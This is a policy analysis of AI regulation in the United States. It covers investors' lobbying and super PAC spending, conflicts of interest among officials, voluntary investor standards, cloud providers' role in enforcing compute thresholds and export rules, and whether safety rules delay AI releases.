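Investors differ in their views on AI rules. The Information reported in July 2026 that Chamath Palihapitiya and Ashton Kutcher had praised Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body. But at an October event in San Francisco that ABC News covered, founders and investors expected the government's hands-off approach to raise the profits of companies building AI for defence and security.

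### The Little Tech Agenda

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the investors' best-known case against regulation in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024). They use "Little Tech" to mean startups, as opposed to the established "Big Tech" companies. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promise to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

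The investors begin by claiming that startups lead American technology. This is partly true of AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both startups. But researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and both labs needed billions of dollars from large technology companies to build on it.

The next premise is that successful companies seek regulatory capture to build "a wall of laws and regulations" that new startups cannot climb. This has happened in other industries. In AI, though, Google and Meta joined startups in opposing California's SB 1047, which is unexpected if they want such a wall. Andreessen and Horowitz also leave out capture that makes rules too weak, which most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed considered the bigger danger.

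They then argue that capture leads to monopoly and stagnation, citing American productivity growth, which is lower than before the 1970s. The cause of the slowdown is disputed. The United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telephones in the late 1970s and the 1980s, but productivity growth stayed low until the mid-1990s.

The weakest premise, which is unstated, is that the firm and startups have the same interests. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) objects that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. His firm has also invested in Elon Musk's xAI and in OpenAI, which is now worth close to $1 trillion. The agenda even includes a complaint that regulators stop large companies from buying startups. Such sales are a good way for investors to get their money back, but they make Big Tech bigger. The firm does need new successful startups for every fund,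 so its interest in keeping the market open to them is real, but it has other interests too.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz was already lobbying against SB 1047 in Sacramento when the agenda appeared. Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill from more than 100 startups. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the bill would harm universities and open-source developers.

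Some of the opponents' claims were misleading. Y Combinator and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz warned that developers could go to jail. The bill required developers to make certain statements to the state under penalty of perjury. But perjury means lying deliberately, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have been a crime.

Lawmakers removed the perjury provision in August 2024. That summer they also limited the bill's effect on companies that adapt other developers' models, which addressed one of the startups' more reasonable complaints. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. The investors wanted to stop it, but it is hard to credit them with the veto, because one of Newsom's stated reasons, that the bill ignored smaller models, was nearly the opposite of their complaint.

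In November 2024, about five weeks after the veto, Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The four argued that governments should regulate AI only where the benefits exceed the costs, and should focus on misuse of the technology. They also wanted to protect open-source AI and let models learn from data much as people do. In their agenda four months earlier, Andreessen and Horowitz had written that incumbents were out to strangle startups, but on safety rules, at least, they had more in common with Microsoft, one of the largest incumbents, than the agenda suggested.

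### Election spending in 2026

Before the 2026 midterms, investors began to spend against individual candidates, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that the network started in August 2025 with about $100 million and a plan to defeat politicians who favoured stricter rules. Its strategy came from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that also took large sums from Andreessen Horowitz (Duong, 2026).

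A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. The table is based mainly on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses federal election records up to 6 November.

| | Leading the Future | Public First and other groups that favour regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to a related non-profit; Dario Amodei, $1 million; AI workers and teachers' unions |
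| Aim | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and freedom for states to regulate |
| Spending on candidates | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Competitive general-election races | Lost all three it chose | Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost; two allied groups defeated all 11 of their targets |

The side that wanted more regulation therefore spent more on candidates. Other totals differ because they count different things. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million for all AI super PACs, using another tracker. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives over $180 million for donations by AI companies and their leaders, including donations to groups that don't have to disclose their donors.

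In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but two months later Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the total at just over $75 million. The larger figure probably includes pledges. Either way, investors supplied a large part of the money, including all of the $25 million that the main committee raised in the first quarter.

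Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's gifts on elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and that opposing groups spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the investors did not gain a reliable ally in the winner, Micah Lasher. He had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

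After that race the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of their spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats, which inflates a network's success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In Florida, both AI networks supported Byron Donalds for governor. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First's advertisements praised his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws, even though overriding them was Leading the Future's main goal.

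Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive races in November, including the South Carolina Senate race, where it had spent $4.8 million. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will now be a federal legislator. The money deserves little credit for these results, because Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and most of the candidates that the pro-regulation groups attacked were Republicans. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85* that more voters cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

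The threat of spending can influence politicians even when the spending fails, because a legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target. That threat looks weaker after November. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had already dropped plans for a second $25 million gift. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

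### Investors in public office

Several investors have also helped make AI policy from inside the government. David Sacks, who founded the venture firm Craft Ventures in 2017, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. He no longer holds that post, but CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser in September 2026. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, was the first employee of Andreessen Horowitz and later its managing partner. Sriram Krishnan, another former partner at the firm, shaped the AI action plan, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

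Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances. The term covers a contract, or a rule aimed at one industry, but not a broad policy that affects many different interests. An official with a conflict can sell the investment, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. A separate ethics rule generally bars officials, for a year, from working on cases involving a former employer. Kupor took office in July 2025, so that year was over before the task force first met, and the rule would not have covered general AI policy anyway.

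Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary adviser who can work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. He and his firm sold many investments, and the White House gave him waivers that let him work on cryptocurrency and AI while keeping other investments. In November 2025 the New York Times counted at least 449 remaining stakes in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules and lost money by serving in government.

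*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to benefit the industry. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that campaigns against AI "red tape", are senior executives at Craft. The filing does not show that Sacks directs the group.

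Defenders of these appointments argue that the government needs people who understand how technology companies grow, and that few of them would serve if they had to sell all their investments first. Shares in private startups are hard to sell quickly, and temporary advisers cannot defer the tax on required sales, as full-time officials can. These are good reasons to seek investors' advice, but weaker ones for letting someone with hundreds of relevant stakes help decide the policy, because an investor without those stakes could offer much the same expertise.

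But access has not given investors control over AI policy. Andreessen and Horowitz said in 2024 that they had discussed AI policy with Trump over dinner, and he later revoked Biden's AI order as promised. By May 2026, however, his administration was considering a formal government review of new models. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) describes this plan as stricter than the voluntary testing the two investors had attacked under Biden. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed a month later.

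### Standards written by investors

A fund can also set safety standards for the companies it invests in. The most prominent attempt came from Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit founded by Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst and two former executives of the payments company Stripe. It published voluntary commitments in November 2023, which about 35 investment firms and 15 other companies signed, including General Catalyst, Bain Capital Ventures, Mayfield, Lux Capital and SoftBank's investment arm.

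The signatories committed to five principles, which Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, summarises along with a longer guide to putting them into practice:

- get the whole organisation to support responsible AI;
- be open about how AI systems work;
- forecast the risks and benefits;
- test products for safety;
- keep improving them.

The Commerce Department, academics and civil society groups commented on drafts of the commitments, according to Government Technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appeared at the launch, Axios (2023) reported. The department did not adopt the commitments as a federal standard, and no one was assigned to check whether signatories kept them.

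Even so, the pledge angered people in the industry who saw it as an invitation to regulate. Some of them treated its signatories as investors to avoid. This reaction points to a weakness in any standard that only some investors adopt, because a promising startup with several offers can take money from a firm that asks fewer questions.

Investors have the most power over a startup before they pay, when they can ask where its training data came from, who tests its product, what the tests found and how it would handle an accident. They can then write the answers into the contract. For example, a fund could promise $10 million to a startup that makes a medical chatbot but hold back half until an outside tester has checked the chatbot's advice. The contract could also require the startup to report serious incidents to its board.

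Holding back money is probably the more effective of these terms. If a startup breaks a safety promise after the fund has paid in full, the fund can sue, but the startup, which the fund partly owns, would pay any damages. The fund can instead press for changes through a board seat, though early investors often own too little to get one.

Several groups have since tried to make such questions routine. Santa Clara University ran a council on ethical guidelines for investing in generative AI from May 2023 to January 2024. Project Liberty's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* drew on consultations with venture firms and the institutions that fund them. Involving those institutions makes sense because they may bear more of the harm from an unsafe product than a venture firm does. A pension fund that invests in AI startups, for example, may also own shares in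 the banks and hospitals that the product could damage.

There is little evidence that any of this has changed what startups do. Barba and Weinstein (2023), in *Will US Venture Capital Rise to the Challenge of Responsibility*, studied the industry through 15 interviews, working sessions with six firms and workshops with 15. These methods can describe investors' practices but cannot measure their effect on startups. The same year, Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reviewed ten venture firms and two startup accelerators active in generative AI. Only one said it checked for human rights problems when deciding whether to invest.

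No published study appears to compare startups funded by signatories of the 2023 commitments with similar startups funded by others. Research on other subjects suggests that investors could make a difference if they tried. Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend showed in 2016 that when new airline routes shortened venture investors' trips to companies they had already funded, those companies produced more patents and were more likely to go public or be acquired. The signatories could provide initial evidence on safety by publishing how many of their companies had an outside safety test before they invested, and how many had one two years later.

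## Cloud providers as hosts, investors and developers

A venture fund loses much of its influence over a startup once it has invested all the money it committed. A cloud provider's influence lasts longer, because its customers need computing power every day and the provider can cut it off. This makes cloud providers an obvious choice to help enforce safety standards. But the three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also own shares in frontier labs and develop models themselves, so they would be policing companies they profit from and compete with.

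### What each role rewards

A company that rents out computing power wants many customers, regardless of which AI lab is most successful. It benefits when open-weight models spread, because running them requires computing power. Amazon and Microsoft both supported the July 2026 letter in favour of such models. A cloud provider has more reason to oppose a rule that stops training runs than one that requires an audit. At a 30% profit margin, turning away a $140 million training run would lose it $42 million in profit. If a provider voluntarily refuses risky customers, they may simply go to a competitor with weaker checks.

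A cloud provider has a stronger interest in a lab's growth when it owns part of the lab. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab restructured in October 2025. The next month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. When a lab like this grows, the provider's stake gains value and its cloud revenue rises, and a rule that slows the lab's growth can reduce both. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such partnerships could also give cloud providers sensitive technical information about the labs.

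Cloud providers that develop their own AI models may benefit when a rule delays a rival. Google sells Gemini, Amazon sells Nova, and Microsoft has the MAI family.

Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of the company and develops competing models. If a safety rule delayed a new Claude model by a month, Google might lose some rental income and its shares in Anthropic might fall in value, but Gemini would probably gain customers. Outsiders cannot easily tell which effect would be largest, so they could infer little about Google's motives from its support for or opposition to such a rule.

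### How a cloud provider could enforce a standard

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers claim, and cut off customers that break the rules. Banks already do similar work under anti-money-laundering laws. The proposal concerns only the few customers that use enough computing to train or run frontier models at scale.

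| Job | What the provider can see or do | What it cannot tell without reading customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Guard the building, update the hardware and block intruders on the network | Whether the customer's own software is secure |
| Record-keeping | Record who paid, which chips they used and for how long | What the customer's programs did |
| Verification | Estimate the amount of computation and recognise a likely training run | Which data the customer used, or whether it ran a safety test |
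| Enforcement | Close an account or reduce its computing | Which model is running on rented chips, so it cannot block just that model |

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to run a cyberattack test before they release it. To estimate the number of operations, a cloud provider can start with the customer's bill. If the customer rented 32,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 10^26.

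That total is only an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have trained several small models or used the chips to answer users' questions. Power use and network traffic help distinguish these cases. A frontier training run keeps a huge number of chips busy at a fairly steady rate, with heavy traffic between them and little to the internet. Interviews with six providers suggested that companies often already collect this kind of data to improve their service.

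Automatic detection looks promising but unproven. Classifiers trained on data from an MIT computing centre reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. But in most such studies, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on only a few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that checked 200 large jobs a year would misclassify about ten, and some of these errors could lead to false reports to a regulator. Heim and colleagues would also have providers ask customers to declare what they were doing and investigate unclear cases.

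The provider cannot confirm that the developer ran the cyber test. It might notice some activity after training, but it would not see the questions or the answers. With confidential computing, a protected part of the chip could eventually run the test and produce a signed result, which the provider could check without seeing the model. Chips with this feature were on sale in 2024, but nobody had fully validated the method for such checks. The result would also prove only that the developer ran a particular test, not that the test was good.

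Cloud providers can therefore enforce a compute threshold much more easily than a standard for what a model can do. This is a serious limitation now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A provider looking only for larger runs would have missed them.

The disclosure also weakens the paper's argument that evasion would be difficult. A lab could try to hide a large training run by splitting it among several providers. Heim and colleagues thought this would take more than ten providers, because each new generation of models usually needed about ten times as much computing as the last. But a lab that can build a frontier model below the threshold doesn't need to split its training run.

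A cloud provider's commercial interests align most closely with the public interest on security. Customers want to keep their models secret, and the public wants to keep dangerous models away from criminals. The paper judged that if both provider and customer had good security, they would stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not expert hackers working for a government. A standard could require stronger protection from any company that hosts frontier models.

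### Rules on customers' identity

American rules on cloud customers began as a response to hackers who rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

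President Biden's October 2023 order extended this to AI. Cloud providers would have to report foreign customers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of the largest computing clusters would have to report their location. American developers had to report their own training runs, but the order gave cloud providers no role in checking those reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, combined the two presidents' orders in its January proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Cloud providers would have to set up identity checks and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the checks.

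In an earlier consultation, companies had told the department that providers normally asked new customers for an email address and a payment method, but had no common set of checks. Some commenters doubted that the rules would work, because skilled hackers could get around them. Others warned that the department's power to block accounts would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. The proposal would also have affected Americans to some extent, since providers can identify foreign customers only by asking everyone where they are from.

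California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers directly. When a customer wanted enough computing to train a covered model, the operator of a large cluster would have had to:

- record who the customer was and why it wanted the computing;
- assess whether it planned to train such a model;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

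The bill applied only to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Reaching that peak takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training. But the example above needed only 32,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations in three months, so a developer could have avoided the check by renting a smaller cluster for longer.

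None of these AI rules is in force. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Commerce Department's proposal had still not been enacted in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The department does not appear to have finalized it since.

A different rule on cloud customers took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that export controls did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if it could not get a licence to import them.

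The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of that gap. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide a lot of computing to firms based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers customers whose ultimate parent is based there. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

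The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100 chips, which would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule adds up the capacity of an operator's linked data centres, so the operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across several of them. A customer could still try to rent smaller amounts from several unrelated companies. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

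Data centre operators now have to find out who ultimately owns their large customers, much as the 2024 proposal intended. But the rule restricts access by nationality, so American labs can rent as much computing as before and Chinese companies may get none, regardless of how carefully they test for safety.

The government also consulted less than in 2024. The rule took effect before the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

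### How standards spread by contract

Cloud providers can impose standards without waiting for a law. They can write requirements into their contracts with customers and suppliers, or get a certificate that customers then come to expect from everyone.

In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business announced that several of its AI services had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate shows that an auditor has checked how the company manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and handles risks, but not that any particular model passed a cyber test. The standard is voluntary, but Microsoft can require the same certificate from companies that supply it with sensitive AI systems.

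Other standards are competing for the same role. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a framework for AI safety audits from the startup AIUC, which consulted several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American firms. If one large cloud provider required such a framework, that could do more to spread it than years of persuading individual buyers.

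Providers also set limits through their terms of use, which they sometimes enforce. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. It said it had reviewed its own business records and had not read the customer's data. A provider can therefore enforce its terms without looking at content, but in this case Microsoft acted only after journalists had found the problem.

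A model marketplace gives the provider more control. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, customers choose among models from several developers, and Amazon runs the one they choose. The provider therefore knows which model each customer uses and can withdraw a model from everyone at once. Heim and colleagues leave these services outside their main proposal, although a provider can probably enforce a safety standard more precisely there than on rented chips.

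Microsoft reported that it had safety-tested DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, before adding it to its marketplace in January 2025. The testing was useful, but Microsoft chose the tests itself and also sold competing models. A customer who disliked Microsoft's safeguards could still download R1 and run it elsewhere.

Government purchasing also spreads standards through the cloud. American agencies generally use cloud services that have security approval under FedRAMP, a programme that sets stricter requirements for more sensitive work. A startup that wants to sell to an agency can build on an approved cloud and rely on the provider's controls for part of its own approval. FedRAMP covers information security, so approval does not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

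### What a startup inherits from its provider

Suppose a ten-person company adapts an open-weight model to screen job applications and runs it on a large provider's cloud. A bank wants to buy the software and asks for evidence that it is secure and fair.

| What the bank asks for | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Guards, locks and cameras at the data centre | The provider |
| Hardware with the latest security updates | The provider |
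| Encryption of applicants' data | The provider offers the tool, and the startup has to use it properly |
| Limits on who can log in | The provider offers the tool, and the startup decides who gets access |
| Records of the data used to adapt the model | The startup |
| Tests for bias against groups of applicants | The startup |
| A way for a person to overrule the software | The startup builds it, and the bank trains its staff to use it |
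| A plan for correcting serious mistakes | The startup and the bank |

The first four rows follow the usual division of security work that Heim and colleagues describe. The provider's audit reports save the startup a lot of money, since a company of ten could not afford to build and guard its own data centre. But the startup still has to supply most of the evidence about AI. The provider's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the provider's own services, so the bank could not use it to check whether the hiring software treats older applicants fairly.

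If the startup used Claude through a marketplace instead, it would also benefit from Anthropic's safety tests and filters. It would still have to test for bias in hiring, because a test for cyberattacks does not measure that. If it trained a model further, it would also have to repeat some of the developer's tests, because further training can weaken the model's safeguards.

Inherited controls also make it harder to leave a provider. If the startup moves to a cheaper local cloud without the same certificates, it has to collect new evidence and ask the bank to approve it. Switching was already rare, with fewer than 1% of cloud customers changing provider each year, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported in July 2025. A standard that lets startups rely on a large provider's paperwork may therefore reduce their costs at first but later weaken their bargaining power.

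### Microsoft and Amazon outside the accord

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch on 29 September 2026, but neither company signed the safety accord, as Stan reported. It is not clear why.

Their absence is weak evidence that they oppose shared safety rules. In July, Nadella had praised Demis Hassabis's proposal for a federally supervised standards body, which would have been stricter than the accord. Both companies had also signed the 2023 White House commitments and the EU's code of practice.

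Of the three large cloud providers, only Google signed the accord and so agreed to hire an outside auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the same promise, but they keep some of their models in data centres that belong to Microsoft and Amazon. An auditor checking how well Anthropic protects its models may need evidence from Amazon, which has no duty under the accord to provide it, though the companies' private contracts might require it to.

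Microsoft and Amazon may also have less influence over the standards the signatories plan to set together. But both still belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where they can discuss many of the same subjects with most of the same companies.

### Competitors as enforcers

Heim and colleagues expect cloud enforcement to have a limited effect on competition because it would apply only to very large providers and customers. This is reassuring for ordinary startups. But many of the customers it would cover are frontier labs whose models compete with the providers' own, so even a rule that affects few companies could distort the market for frontier AI.

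Verifying training runs could teach providers too much about their rivals. A provider would need to know when a run started, how much computing it used and when it ended. It can already work out much of this from its billing records, but a legal duty would give it a reason to study the data more closely. Providers might also have to share information to catch customers that split a run among several providers, which Heim and colleagues acknowledge could raise antitrust problems.

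A provider could also use a safety check to delay a competitor. If it held up the 32,000-chip run for two weeks at $2 per chip-hour, the idle chips would cost about $21.5 million, and the lost time could matter more to the lab than the money. Even an honest provider would face suspicion if it stopped a rival's run shortly before releasing its own model.

The provider has the opposite temptation with a lab it partly owns. The paper warns that the two companies have strong incentives to "collude on false reporting", since both profit from rapid progress. The problem is worse when a lab owns its data centres, as Google, Meta and xAI do, because no outside provider can check it. A scheme that relied only on cloud providers would therefore be strictest on labs that rent most of their computing.

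Biden's 2023 order, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, had the same tension. It gave cloud providers new reporting duties and also called for action against dominant firms that use their computing power to disadvantage competitors.

Heim and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- spot checks on cloud providers, and possibly licences for them;
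- a register of sales of advanced chips, so that companies cannot hide large clusters;
- a whistleblower scheme;
- direct inspections of labs that own their computing;
- a right of appeal for customers that lose access;
- limits on the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

A whistleblower scheme and a right of appeal would cost little and could start soon. Limits on partnerships would address the conflict more directly, but could also cut off money and computing power that smaller labs need to compete with Google. A chip register would help officials find hidden data centres, but it would not stop a known provider from favouring its own models.

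In December 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would not use private data about independent sellers to help its own retail business, which set a precedent for separating a company's roles without breaking it up. A similar rule could stop a cloud provider's model developers from seeing the information its compliance staff collect. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company was obeying it, so the rule would need regular audits.

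The best protection is probably to give providers little discretion. A regulator could issue a receipt when a lab reports a large training run, and the provider would only have to check that the receipt was valid. The provider could cut off the lab for a safety violation only if the regulator ordered it to, and the lab would appeal to the regulator. But no American agency has clear authority to run such a system for domestic labs. Until one does, providers can enforce only their own terms, and a lab that loses access to computing has to appeal to a company that may be selling a rival model.

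## Whether safety rules slow AI development

Many people in industry and government expect safety rules to delay AI labs, much as losing its computing for two weeks would put a lab behind its competitors. In June 2026 the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to FOX 13's *Trump's new AI executive order*. Supporters of safety rules often reply that the rules need not slow development. Both sides tend not to specify what would slow down.

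### Four meanings of "slow"

| What becomes slower | How to measure it | A rule that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a given model | Days between the end of the lab's own testing and the first sale | A government review before release |
| Research | Time until someone builds a model with a given ability | A limit on using new models for AI research |
| Formation of new companies | Startups founded or funded each year | Paperwork that costs a small firm as much as a large one |
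| Adoption | Share of hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI | Duties on anyone who uses AI for high-risk decisions |

A rule can cause one of these delays without the others. For example, Anthropic is voluntarily postponing its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this will delay dangerous AI abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so customers could wait six weeks longer for a product while research hardly slows.

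It is easier to show that safety rules need not slow AI development than to show that a particular law does not. A supporter can show the first by describing one useful rule that causes no delay, but the second requires comparing what happened under the law with what would have happened without it. Showing that a good rule is possible therefore does not defend any actual bill. Nor does finding one law that delayed a product show that every safety law would.

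### The argument that rules need not slow development

The argument has four premises:

1. Careful developers already do most of what the rules would require.
2. Developers can do the safety work alongside the rest of development.
3. The rules prevent accidents and improvised government action, which would cost more time.
4. Buyers trust tested products more, so they adopt AI sooner.

California's SB 53 supports the claim that safety rules mostly require what companies already do, since the largest labs were publishing safety frameworks before the law required them. But the average signatory of the 2023 White House commitments could show that it had kept only about half of its promises, so a binding version would have meant real work for many companies. Supporters can answer that the rule exists for those companies, and that the public loses little if a company can no longer save time by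 skipping a test. This is a good answer, but supporters who give it concede that the rule slows some developers.

The claim also weakens as rules become more demanding. Dario Amodei's November plan would make a company assess risks every time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The company would also have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic began working with such evaluators only after his September essay.

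A lab can do much of its safety work while it develops a model, including writing tests, securing its computers and training filters against misuse. But the work also needs skilled people, and Anthropic has had to take them from elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were moving in late November. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches.

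A company can hire more safety staff, but experienced people are scarce and new hires take time to train. Until it has enough staff, extra safety work will probably slow some research, even if the two run in parallel. Anthropic did get some benefit from the time it lost. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although that figure doesn't indicate how serious they were.

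The events of June 2026 support the claim about improvised government action. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials approved access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer. Anthropic needed two and a half weeks to get its models back on sale. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that at the end of July, companies still did not know how the voluntary review would work, which models it would cover or whether it was truly voluntary.

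It is harder to establish whether a rule prevents more delay than it causes. Suppose it delays each of a lab's six models a year by ten days, so that customers spend 60 days a year using an older model than they otherwise would. They lose about 18 days to an interruption like Anthropic's, so the rule would have to prevent more than three of those a year to save time overall. If the rule instead guarded against an accident that would stop all releases for 180 days, it would have to cut the yearly chance of such an accident by 33 percentage points to break even, which is still a lot to expect. But if the rule delayed each model by only one day, a cut of about 3 points would be enough.

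These figures slightly understate the rule's benefit, because losing a model already in use does more damage than waiting for a new one. A business that depends on the model may have to stop serving its customers. Even so, a rule saves time mainly when it adds very little delay.

Safety rules also cannot prevent every accident. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had the state permits it needed to operate in California when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. California suspended the permits, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept operating and expanded. The permit system probably made it easier for officials to stop one company without stopping the whole industry.

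In its 2025 action plan, the US government attacks "red tape" but also gives some support to the claim about trust. It calls slow adoption the main obstacle to realising AI's potential, and blames distrust and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks, especially in fields like healthcare. But it also blames complex regulation, so a new rule could slow adoption if hospitals had to follow it on top of existing ones. Many customers are also buying AI without waiting for it to be certified, as Anthropic's rapid revenue growth shows. Trust probably matters most to cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks.

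### A 30-day review, worked through

The delay from a pre-release review depends mainly on when the review starts and whether a reviewer is free. Suppose a lab finishes testing a new model every 60 days, and reviewers need 30 days for each one. The table shows the day each model is released.

| | No review | Review starts after the lab's own tests | 20 days of the review overlap with the lab's tests |
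|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 70 |
| Second model | Day 120 | Day 150 | Day 130 |
| Third model | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 190 |

If a 30-day review starts after the lab finishes its own tests, every model is released 30 days late. Models still come out 60 days apart, because the lab builds the next one while reviewers examine the last. The lab therefore releases five models instead of six in the first year, and six a year after that. If 20 days of the review overlap with internal testing, each model is only ten days late. For the two to overlap, the lab has to give reviewers a nearly finished model and then avoid changing it so much that the results no longer apply.

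Some models will fail their first 30-day review. If one in five does, and the lab needs 30 days to fix the model before another 30-day review, the average delay rises from 30 days to 42.

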